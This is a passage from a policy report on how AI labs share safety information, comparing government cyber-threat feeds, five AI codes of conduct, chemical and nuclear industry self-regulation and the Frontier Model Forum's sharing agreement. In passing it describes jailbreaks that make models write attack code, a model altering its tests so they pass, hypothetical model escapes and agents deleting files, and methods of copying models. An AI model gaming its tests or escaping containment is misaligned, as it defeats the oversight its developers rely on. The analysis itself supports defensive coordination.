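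| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The swings mostly reflect the decisions of two participants. A federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items stopped in 2022 because of unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system into AIS, according to The Washington Times (2024). The recovery in 2024 came from a private cybersecurity platform that joined that March and passed on indicators from its customers. It supplied 89 percent of the items in the feed open to all participants and 83 percent of those in the federal feed.

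The totals also seem to count many items twice, because the same indicator can appear in both feeds. If the platform gave equal amounts to each, it accounted for about 8.8 million of the 10.3 million, and everyone else supplied about 1.5 million, not much more than the total for 2023. These numbers also need some caution, because the inspector general's auditors could not confirm the volumes for 2019 and 2020 from CISA's contradictory and incomplete records.

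Most participants received indicators but didn't share any. DHS OIG (2020) found that 2 of 188 participants shared indicators with CISA through the scheme in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018. Free riding is one possible explanation, since the feed is free and nobody can lose access for contributing nothing. The inspector general's 2022 review, *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing*, found others. Smaller companies and agencies often lacked the staff and software to turn a report into the required format, although they could describe an attack in an email. Some federal agencies held back because foreign governments and companies also receive some of the feeds. CISA also did little to recruit contributors.

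The number of participants understates how many organizations AIS reaches. CyberScoop notes that some participants are ISACs, which may represent hundreds of organizations, so a bank can benefit from AIS without connecting to it. This also makes it harder to tell who uses the shared information and for what.

Participants repeatedly complained about the quality of the indicators. For the 2020 review, 11 of the 17 participants who gave their views said that indicators lacked the context they needed to choose a response, and only five called the program effective or helpful. A typical indicator might be a server address with no explanation of why it was bad or whether it was still in use. By 2022 participants also reported false alarms, including harmless addresses listed as threats. A company that blocks such an address may cut off its own customers, and after that happens a few times its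 staff will trust the feed less. CISA responded by expanding the list of addresses that the system should never flag. In March 2022 it released a new version of the system with more room for context and a score for how far other evidence supports an indicator.

By 2025 the private companies the inspector general interviewed called AIS useful and effective. But only 10 of the 135 participants the auditors approached gave any feedback, and companies that like a service are probably more willing to discuss it. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, roughly four times what NASA pays for its aviation reporting system.

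Other assessments of the 2015 Act are more favorable. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a brief review by Congress's audit agency, concluded that the Act had helped sharing between the government and others. It also said that before the Act, organizations outside the federal government had no readily available way to share threat information. This is hard to reconcile with FS-ISAC, which had been running for 16 years by then, unless GAO meant automated exchange with the government. The Wiley Rein article credits the Act with strengthening the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telecommunications networks. Companies and the FBI worked together to contain the intruders and sent information to 80 other countries. The article does not explain how much of this would have happened without the Act.

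None of this evidence shows how many attacks the sharing prevented. Finding out would require comparing break-ins at companies that used the indicators with break-ins at similar companies that did not, but the official reviews mostly counted items and asked for opinions. The mechanism is fairly convincing, because blocking an address stops traffic to it. The large totals are much weaker evidence, since a million outdated addresses may protect a bank less than one current address with a good explanation.

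### Why an AI warning is harder to use

AI labs could exchange some information this way. If a group uses one lab's model to write malicious software, the group's network addresses and payment details are ordinary indicators, and another lab's software can block them. The same goes for accounts that a company uses for adversarial distillation, training a rival model on another firm's outputs without permission. Daniel told Roll Call that the Act's definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires, but Congress should update them to include distillation attacks.

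Jailbreaks are less suited to this kind of sharing than malware is. A lab that receives one can try it on its own model within minutes and block that exact text, but an attacker can reword the request in countless ways. Although malware authors also disguise their files, their software still has to run and often has to contact a server, which gives defenders something to look for. To stop a whole family of jailbreaks, the lab has to understand the method, train its model or filters against it, and test whether the change worked and whether the model now refuses harmless requests.

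Bad behavior that no attacker provoked is even less like a server address. Suppose a lab discovers that its model passes programming tests by altering the tests instead of fixing the code. Other labs would have no address to block or file to match, and the first lab would have no patch to send them, because the behavior comes from how it trained its own model. They would need to know what tasks the lab used in training, how it graded the answers, how it noticed the problem and what reduced it. An engineer would have to write all that down, and much of it might be a trade secret. Participants in AIS complained about missing context even when their software could act on an indicator without it, and for labs receiving a report like this one, the context would be nearly all of the value.

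The legal protection also becomes less certain. A technique that makes a model reveal another customer's private data looks like a security vulnerability, so the 2015 Act may well cover it. A report that a model cheats on its tests involves no attacker and perhaps no threat to a computer system, so the Act probably doesn't cover it. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill to keep antitrust law from deterring work on AI security risks, and others have proposed an ISAC for AI. Such a center could adopt FS-ISAC's membership rules and labels fairly easily, but its analysts would have a harder job because they would have to reproduce a failure on several companies' models before they could tell the others what to look for.

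## Codes of conduct: what AI firms promised about sharing, and what they kept

The 2015 Act protects a company that warns its competitors about an attack, but it doesn't require companies to do so. AI labs have made most of their promises to share information with one another in codes of conduct. The leading labs have signed five important codes since 2023. All five cover sharing safety information, though one does so with little more than a promise to hold meetings.

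Who backs a code affects what can happen to a company that ignores it. An industry body can make compliance a condition of membership and expel offenders. A government that brokers a code can instead threaten to regulate if companies break their promises. No industry body wrote any of the five AI codes. Governments brokered or commissioned four, and Meta's chief executive drafted the other, which President Trump then signed and announced.

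### The five codes

The Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 signatories. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple joined the following year. In the second commitment, the companies promised to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They also promised to establish or join a forum for this, and four of them founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023.

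The commitment to "work toward" sharing binds a company to very little, because it sets no deadline and doesn't define what the company must share. A lab that found a serious jailbreak could keep it secret for a year and still maintain that it was working toward sharing. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

The British and South Korean governments brokered the next code, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including xAI, which had not joined the American code, and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The code's list of good practices repeats the promise to work toward information sharing. The signatories also agreed to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details too sensitive to publish, "as appropriate".

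The main promise at Seoul was that each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it would recognize severe risks from its models and respond to them. Some labs already had one, and in such cases a code mostly describes what a company was already doing. OpenAI, which signed the Seoul commitments, had published its framework after the Bletchley summit of November 2023.

The Seoul commitments carry no penalty of their own, but California's SB-53 has since given the frameworks some force. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, explain that the law requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it. It is still unclear what counts as a violation. The law may also discourage specific promises, because a lab that writes "we will warn other developers within a week" into its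 framework could be fined for missing the deadline, a risk it could avoid by leaving warnings out.

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act for these models. Most of the large American labs signed, but xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. Fines under the Act can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

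Suppose a lab's model escapes a test environment and seriously damages another company's systems. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the code's ninth commitment requires the lab to notify the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on the severity. The lab must describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it and the root cause. It must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that. These incident reporting rules are far more exact than anything in the other codes. But the reports go to the authorities, so a second lab whose model has the same weakness will learn of it only if the authorities or the first lab choose to pass on a warning.

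The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026 is one page long. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the idea and circulated the draft. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and administration officials helped shape the text. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the Accord as Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures, including break-ins by the labs' own agents. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the other leaders agreed to the Accord, but neither company signed it.

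Most of the accord concerns what happens inside each company. According to the text quoted in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each signatory will monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and assign oversight to a board committee. The only clause about other companies is a promise to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems". Engineers could use these meetings to tell one another about recent failures, but the promise doesn't require it. Companies could also keep the promise by using the meetings only to agree on a format for audit reports.

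The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that even these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that nobody can enforce it in court.

The Accord's signatories also only partly overlap with the FMF's members. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta belong to both. Microsoft and Amazon exchange information through the FMF but did not sign the Accord, while xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord but are not in the FMF. A lesson raised at an Accord meeting would therefore not automatically reach every FMF member, or vice versa.

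France brokered the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which appeared on November 9, 2026. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counts six countries and ten companies among the first signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. (Accounts differ on Japan, which Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* lists as an endorser and BetaKit does not.)

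The Paris Call is more specific about sharing than the American codes. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account, based on a statement from the French presidency. The signatories promised to strengthen early warnings and notices of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control over an AI system. They also promised to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers, which might reveal incidents that companies would rather keep quiet.

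The signatories have not decided how warnings would be shared and have agreed only to study whether to create a dedicated international mechanism. The presidency's statement contains no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that such promises never work unless somebody follows up on them. "Never" is probably too strong, but none of the codes without a regulator has produced a public record of warnings sent.

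| Code | Brokered or drafted by | Notable developers outside it | Who would learn of a lab's problem | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Biden administration | xAI | Other companies and governments, at the lab's discretion | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Britain and South Korea | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Mainly the lab's home government | None in the code, but California can fine a lab that violates its own framework |
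| EU code of practice, 2025 | Experts working for the European Commission | Meta | European authorities | Possible fines under the AI Act |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Zuckerberg, with help from Huang and US officials | Microsoft, Amazon | The lab's own board and auditor | None |
| Paris Call, 2026 | France | Google, Meta | Not yet decided | None |

OpenAI and Anthropic signed all five codes. Google signed all but the Paris Call, and Microsoft all but the Accord. The leading labs have mostly been willing to sign, so refusals do not explain why the promises are weak. The wording about sharing with competitors has barely changed. In 2023 the companies said they would work toward telling one another about dangers, and more than three years later none of the five codes contains a firm duty to do so. The precise duties added since then are owed to regulators or to a company's own board.

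### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most careful attempt to check whether companies kept their promises. They broke the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase quoted from the text. They searched each company's own publications up to December 31, 2024, for evidence on every indicator, both by hand and with an AI search tool. A company earned one point for an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the phrase described, and zero if not. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

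The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed last, scored lowest, at 13 percent. Four of the indicators concern information sharing.

| Indicator | Companies that earned the point | Share | What usually earned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 | 56.3% | Public evidence of an exchange |
| Shares information with government | 2 of 16 | 12.5% | An agreement giving a US government institute access to models for testing |
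| Has a forum or mechanism for sharing | 16 of 16 | 100% | Membership in a consortium run by the same institute |
| The forum shares information on risks | 7 of 16 | 43.8% | Membership in the FMF |

The perfect score is the least informative. Every company got it by belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a large group that the government organized to work on testing and standards. Joining is easy, and the researchers found no evidence that companies used the consortium to give the government nonpublic information. Without that indicator, the companies earned 18 of the 48 remaining points, or 37.5 percent.

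Even those 18 points are a generous measure of sharing. OpenAI and Anthropic earned their points for sharing with government because they had signed agreements that let the institute test their models. Testing may reveal dangers, but it is different from a company reporting to officials that something has gone wrong. Most of the seven companies credited with having a forum that shares risks earned the point largely through the FMF, whose members signed their sharing agreement only in March 2025. That was about 20 months after the first companies made the commitment, and after the scoring had closed. Members may have exchanged information informally before then, but the score mostly shows that they belonged to a body through which they could share it.

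FMF members scored much higher overall than the other companies, averaging 74 percent against 41. The result is slightly circular, since FMF membership itself helped to earn points. But at most two of the 30 indicators could have favored members in this way, which would explain less than 7 points of the roughly 34-point gap. The better explanation is that the members are large labs with safety staff, published policies and a lot of public attention. The scores cannot show whether the commitments changed what the companies did, because there is no record of what the same companies would have done without them.

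The finding on sharing agrees with earlier reporting. In 2024, on the first anniversary of the commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on testing and watermarking but less evidence of progress on information sharing. This makes sense if companies first keep the promises that also improve their products. Testing a model before release helps a lab improve it, while telling a rival about a flaw mostly benefits the rival.

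### Grading the safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed what 12 companies promised rather than what they did. They graded the safety frameworks the companies published after Seoul against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, which means that much of the shortfall is in measures at least one competitor has already promised to take.

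Most companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step or would take it "as appropriate", which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether they have kept their promises. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of AI companies' policies, Anthropic made the firmest promise to inform outsiders. It said it would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's second safety level. Google DeepMind wrote that it would "aim to share relevant information" with appropriate authorities if a model posed a serious and unmitigated risk to public safety. The institute found no comparable commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

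All of those promises concern sharing with governments. As evidence of sharing with other developers, the institute cited the same FMF agreement for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but it found the details of how they used the agreement unclear. It found no public sign that xAI systematically shares with industry partners. Outsiders therefore have only one agreement as evidence of whether the labs keep their promise to one another, and they must rely on the FMF's own account of what is shared under it.

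Public documents are poor evidence of confidential exchanges. Suppose one lab sends ten jailbreaks to its competitors in a year and publishes nothing about it, perhaps because the recipients' models are still vulnerable. Another lab announces that it has joined a sharing forum and never sends anything. A researcher scoring public evidence would give the first lab zero and the second at least one point. Wang and colleagues acknowledge one part of this problem, that public evidence can miss real sharing. They note that the companies promised to publish only some of what they do, and that a company may have no right to reveal what it has exchanged with others.

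The scores therefore do not prove how much sharing took place. Wang and colleagues recommend that future codes require each company to publish, for instance after six months, what it has done to meet each commitment. For sharing, a lab could publish how many warnings it had sent and received, how quickly it had sent them, and how many had led it to change a model, without describing a single vulnerability. Labs might pad these counts, as the millions of duplicate indicators in the government's cyber feed suggest, but the counts would at least distinguish the two labs in the example.

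### What happened in chemicals

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, is probably the best-studied example of an industry promising to behave better. The American chemical makers' trade association adopted it in 1988, four years after the Bhopal disaster, and made participation a condition of membership. Members agreed to follow management practices for areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. During the code's first decade, they assessed their own progress without mandatory outside audits, and the association did not expel companies for falling short.

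*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the chemical industry's code worked by comparing members with chemical companies that had not joined. It used the reports of toxic releases that American factories must file with the government, covering 1987 to 1996, and adjusted for the toxicity of the chemicals and for differences in size and line of business. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

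One explanation is that companies with bad records had the most to gain from joining, because they could display the code's logo and carry on much as before without anyone checking. Members may also have faced harder cuts than non-members, which the comparison might not fully capture. Still, the result is hard to call a success. Barnett and King found that once the code existed, an accident at one chemical firm no longer lowered the share prices of others, so the code seems to have reassured investors while members were cleaning up more slowly than non-members.

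The record on accidents is better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), estimated that participation in Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants. Both findings can be right, because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A code without sanctions may be enough to help companies do what is already in their interest, but too weak to make them sacrifice that interest for somebody else's benefit. Telling a competitor about a flaw is closer to cutting pollution than to preventing an explosion, because much of the benefit goes to others.

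### What happened in nuclear power

Nuclear power companies built a much stricter system. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. They recovered in time, but the operators at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, never got a proper warning. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open there, the operators made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

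The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up in response, passes lessons between plants and also inspects them. Roughly every two years, a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other companies visits each plant. The inspectors watch people work and check whether the plant has acted on the lessons it received. They then grade the plant. The grade is confidential, but the heads of the other operating companies learn it at a private annual meeting.

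A bad grade also costs money. The operators jointly own a company that insures their plants against damage, and it requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can go further and close a plant.

Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how these pressures worked at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticized the plant's management for years, but the company did not take it seriously until 1987, when the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a damning assessment of its management, and the company's top executives soon left.

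American plants became much more reliable in the decades after INPO began. As with aviation, it is hard to say how much of this the institute achieved, because every operator joined at about the same time and the commission was tightening its own rules. The case for INPO rests more on its ability to find out whether a company is hiding something, and on the consequences for companies that do.

Inspection could make the hypothetical lab from the start, which loses 7 by sharing a lesson, much more willing to share. If rivals noticed only one in ten of the lessons it withheld, the lab would share only if it valued a gain in the next round at 62 percent or more of the same gain today. If inspectors found half of the withheld lessons, the threshold would fall to about 25 percent. If an insurer also charged the lab an extra 14 for each withheld lesson the inspectors found, the expected charge for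 withholding a lesson would be 7, which would cancel the saving even in a single round.

### Which of the two the AI codes resemble

The AI codes are much closer to Responsible Care in its first decade. The companies that signed the 2023 commitments judged their own compliance, and nobody could expel them. Investors and politicians saw a list of signatories, which careless companies could join as easily as careful ones. The AI codes are weaker in one respect: researchers could check the chemical companies' promises against pollution figures that the law required them to report, but nobody keeps a comparable record of the warnings that AI labs fail to send.

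The Accord moves some way toward the nuclear model by introducing outside auditors and making each board responsible for fixing the problems they find. This could be a real improvement, since Stelling and colleagues had identified independent oversight as one of the frameworks' main gaps, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could receive clean reports from auditors who checked quite different things. The results go to each company's board, and no insurer or group of competitors has to see them.

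The EU's regulators can impose fines, which gives them part of the role that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission plays for INPO. But Europe's AI industry has no counterpart to INPO itself, through which people who run similar systems visit one another and check that each has learned from the others' mistakes.

AI labs would find that half hard to copy. When INPO began, most American utilities had a local monopoly on selling electricity, so an engineer from one company could inspect another's reactor without learning anything that would win away its customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks watching Anthropic train its models would learn a lot of commercially valuable information. Chemical companies competed with each other, as AI labs do, which is another reason to expect AI codes to turn out like theirs.

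An auditor that worked for several labs could replace visits from competitors if the labs let it pass lessons between them with names and trade secrets removed. The Accord would be a natural place for a rule allowing this, because its signatories have already promised to hire auditors and to meet regularly about standards. So far, under the Accord, an auditor reports only to the company it audits.

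## The Frontier Model Forum agreement and direct exchanges between labs

The labs' 2023 promises led to one working channel between competitors. When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, they told it to set up trusted, secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. Its members did not sign an agreement to share such information with each other until March 2025.

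Part of the delay came from building the organization. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* shows that the Forum named an executive director in October 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Much of the rest seems to have been legal work. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the Forum spent about a year with its members' experts and lawyers, deciding what the firms could share and setting up legal protections. The lawyers were cautious largely because of antitrust law. Banks had moved faster with FS-ISAC, which they opened the year after President Clinton's directive, without a statute to protect them.

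Before the agreement, the FMF helped notify researchers at its other member firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models. This raised few legal objections because the two companies were making the information public anyway. The agreement was supposed to cover information that a lab would not publish.

### What the agreement allows

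The FMF is small, and its members control it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), its board has one representative from each of the six member companies, most of them policy or public affairs staff. Its revenue in the 2025 financial year was $3 million, about what NASA pays each year to run its aviation reporting system, and the FMF also has to write guidance on best practice and support research. It probably can't afford many analysts, so engineers at the member companies must do most of the analysis of what they receive.

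The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, but has no category for incidents. The FMF's examples of vulnerabilities are mostly attacks, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning. If a lab's agent deleted a customer's files without anyone attacking it, the lab could perhaps report this as a weakness that compromises safety, or under "model autonomy", which the FMF lists among the capabilities of concern. But it would be using a scheme designed for something else. The lack of an incident category is a little odd, because the FMF argues that voluntary channels are the right place for near misses.

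The Frontier Model Forum says it kept the scope narrow so that the engineers who fix these problems would get information they could act on. Users of the government's cyber feed complained of millions of indicators with too little context, which supports this reasoning.

Recipients may use what they learn in nine ways. The examples in the table illustrate what a lab might do with a rival's jailbreak.

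| Permitted use | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Search its own records for accounts that have tried the same trick |
| Safe development of models | Generate similar prompts and train its model to refuse them |
| Incident response | Plan what staff will do if the jailbreak spreads online |
| Model evaluations | Add the jailbreak to its automated tests |
| Safeguards | Adjust the filter that screens users' requests |
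| Safety research | Study why prompts of this kind work |
| Safety guidance | Change its internal rules on which tests a model must pass |
| Monitoring and detection | Set an alert for unusual activity that follows the same pattern |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check its own systems for the weakness and repair it |

Any other use is off limits. This rule is easy to follow for jailbreaks, which have few uses besides attack and defense, but harder to follow for information about capabilities. If Google learned that an unreleased Anthropic model could run a complicated biology project by itself, it could use that information to design safety tests for such models, but not to plan a competing product. Its staff would still know, and it is hard to prove why a company changed its plans. I therefore expect labs to share jailbreaks more readily than information about what their models can do.

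The FMF's own account of its results fits this, because it mentions jailbreaks and safety protocols but no capability that one member revealed to the others.

The FMF says that its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it has not published the agreement or described how these systems work. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a report carries the sender's name, who inside each company may read it, or what happens to a member that misuses it. Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, told Congress that the arrangement is a voluntary side agreement that every member has joined (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). A member could presumably sign it and never send anything.

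### One jailbreak from lab to lab

A tester at one lab might find a prompt that gets the lab's model to write working code for breaking into a power company. The Frontier Model Forum's public statements document some of the steps by which a second lab might then get a fix, and the rest are inferred.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The first lab confirms that the jailbreak works and falls under the agreement | Documented in part: the agreement covers jailbreaks and is meant for serious risks such as cyberattacks |
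| Its lawyers or security staff approve sending it | Inferred: lawyers helped to define the scope, but the FMF does not say that they review each item |
| The lab shares it through the FMF's private channel | Documented: members have shared whole collections of jailbreaks |
| Safety engineers at the second lab receive it | Documented in outline: the FMF says it connects the teams that build solutions, but not how quickly |
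| They try it on their own model | Inferred: the agreement permits it, and there would be little point in receiving it otherwise |
| They retrain the model or change a filter, and test the result | Documented only in general: the FMF reports "concrete safety and security improvements" |
| They tell the first lab what worked | Inferred, and the least certain step |

The last step affects whether the first lab will share again. Sharing benefits the first lab if the second lab's engineers reply with a better filter, but it only helps a competitor if they fix their own model and say nothing.

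The second lab also has to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and members long had no common way to rank them. In the autumn of 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released a rating scheme, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The scheme scores a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A short prompt that gives anyone working attack code would rate far above one that takes an expert weeks to develop and produces textbook material.

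Hart Rossman, a security executive at Amazon Web Services, said that the industry had lacked an agreed method for rating jailbreaks. The collections that members exchanged in the first year therefore probably arrived without comparable ratings, and each recipient had to sort them itself. The scheme is still preliminary. The FMF is testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores, and is taking public comments until December 21, 2026.

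### What the first year produced

The fullest account of results is the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026. Besides the jailbreaks and safety protocols, it mentions resources for handling dual-use prompts, which could come from either a defender or an attacker. For example, if a model refuses to explain how a certain piece of malware avoids detection, it fails the security analyst who needs the answer, but a full explanation may help a criminal. The members used the agreement to develop documents on how models should respond to such prompts in biology and cybersecurity, along with test data.

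This is useful work, and it may be easier to share than a list of failures because agreeing on where to draw a line doesn't embarrass anyone. The FMF said it would share more about these resources publicly later in 2026. In September, its publications list had no title devoted to them.

The FMF has not published how many items the members shared, who sent them, or how long fixes took, and it has given no example of one lab fixing a weakness because another had warned it. The page on information sharing in its annual report defines the three categories but gives no figures. The FMF's statements would therefore be true whether one lab had sent a folder of jailbreaks and two others had adjusted their filters, or the six had exchanged hundreds of reports and acted on most of them within days.

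The improvements are probably real, because staff at six companies would know if they weren't. The FMF has good reason to keep the jailbreaks themselves secret, but not how many there are. In March 2025 it proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into those developers should publish, those they should share only with trusted experts and those they should keep private. Nobody has publicly applied the same approach to the information the companies exchange.

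### The firms outside

Like xAI, startups and smaller companies are outside the FMF, as Schnabel and Crane point out. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record on safety, and intends to contribute. These conditions make the members easier to trust, but they also exclude companies with a weak safety record, whose users might gain the most from a warning.

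Letting more companies in would make leaks more likely. If each recipient of a jailbreak had a 2 percent chance of leaking it (an invented figure), the chance of a leak would be about 10 percent with five recipients and 26 percent with 15. In a larger group, it would also be harder to notice who never contributes. Members could limit the risk of leaks by sending newcomers only the less dangerous material, or by warning them only after fixing their own models, although a late warning would leave the newcomers' users exposed for longer.

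In February 2026 the FMF said it intended to try out sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement. Its September list of publications included nothing about a trial, and there is no public sign that one has begun.

In June, Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, arguing that building on trusted relationships is faster. The FMF runs one of those channels, so it has an interest in this advice. The argument is reasonable for the six members but weaker for a startup that has no existing channel.

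### Adversarial distillation

The best-documented case of rivals sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum concerns adversarial distillation. In its simplest form, someone asks another firm's model many questions and, without permission, trains a cheaper model to imitate the answers. The copy can gain much of the original's ability without its safeguards.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes more refined methods of copying a model. Many try to extract the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Labs usually hide most of this from users because it makes excellent training material. Someone copying a model can ask it to show its working on hard science problems, correct a draft argument, or grade an answer and explain its criteria. Another method trains a second program to tell the copy's answers from the original's,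 then adjusts the copy until the program can't tell them apart.

Each of these requests can have an innocent purpose. Teachers want worked solutions, and companies often use one model to grade another's answers. A lab therefore can't judge intent from a single request and has to look for patterns across many accounts.

Pooling information should help here. A copier that wants 3 million answers could open 1,000 accounts at each of three labs and send 1,000 questions from each account, which might look like ordinary business use. If one lab noticed that 50 of its accounts connected from the same few servers, it could share the addresses, and the other two could look for matching accounts. Schnabel and Crane cite a think tank's list of what labs might exchange, including account details, network origins, patterns of behavior and hashed prompts. By comparing hashes, two labs could learn that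 they had received the same question without seeing each other's customer data. The copier could defeat a simple hash by changing one word, so patterns of behavior are probably more durable evidence.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its models. OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was still extracting results from American models, and Google reported more attempts to copy its own. Two months later, Bloomberg reported, relying mainly on unnamed sources, that the three American companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect such attempts (carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*). OpenAI confirmed its participation, while Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment. The sources said that sharing remained limited because the companies were unsure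 what antitrust guidance allowed.

Meserole was more specific when he took questions from a House subcommittee on June 4, according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). He said the FMF had needed to take "a fairly conservative approach" even to discuss how to identify distillation. Its members had not discussed how to counter it.

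When labs discuss how to identify copiers, they can compare signs of copying, and each can then decide alone whether to close an account. A discussion of countermeasures might cover whether they should all ban the same customer, hide more of their models' reasoning or release new models to fewer people at first. Lawyers worry more about these subjects because they involve competitors agreeing on whom to serve and what to sell.

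This also helps reconcile the Bloomberg story with Schnabel and Crane, who write that American companies are not collaborating to stop distillation. The companies may exchange clues without coordinating their responses. It is unclear how detailed the clues are. Meserole described conversations about how to identify distillation, which could mean general methods rather than the addresses of particular accounts. Meserole spoke only for the FMF, and two labs could have talked directly with each other.

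Nobody has shown that the sharing has reduced distillation, and even the size of the problem is uncertain. Meserole said that foreign models now trail American ones by four to six months, down from 12 to 18, and suspected a connection with distillation. Schnabel and Crane also cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which estimated a smaller change in cyber capabilities, with models that anyone can download trailing closed ones by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. The two comparisons cover different models and abilities. Chinese labs also do capable research of their own, and as of April the American companies had not published evidence of how much of China's progress depended on copying.

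Labs also have unusually strong incentives to share information about distillation. A lab that warns its rivals about a copier blames an outsider, and it gains if they act, because a cheap imitation of a rival's model would compete with its own products too. Warning them about an accident requires it to admit a failure, and most of the benefit goes to them. According to the Bloomberg story, US officials estimated that unauthorized distillation costs American labs billions of dollars a year in profit. Chinese state media, as quoted in Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026), took the cooperation as a sign of American anxiety about China's progress. There are also safety reasons to stop the spread of models without safeguards, but the labs' willingness to cooperate against a common competitor is weak evidence that they would tell one another about their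 own mistakes.

### Testing each other's models

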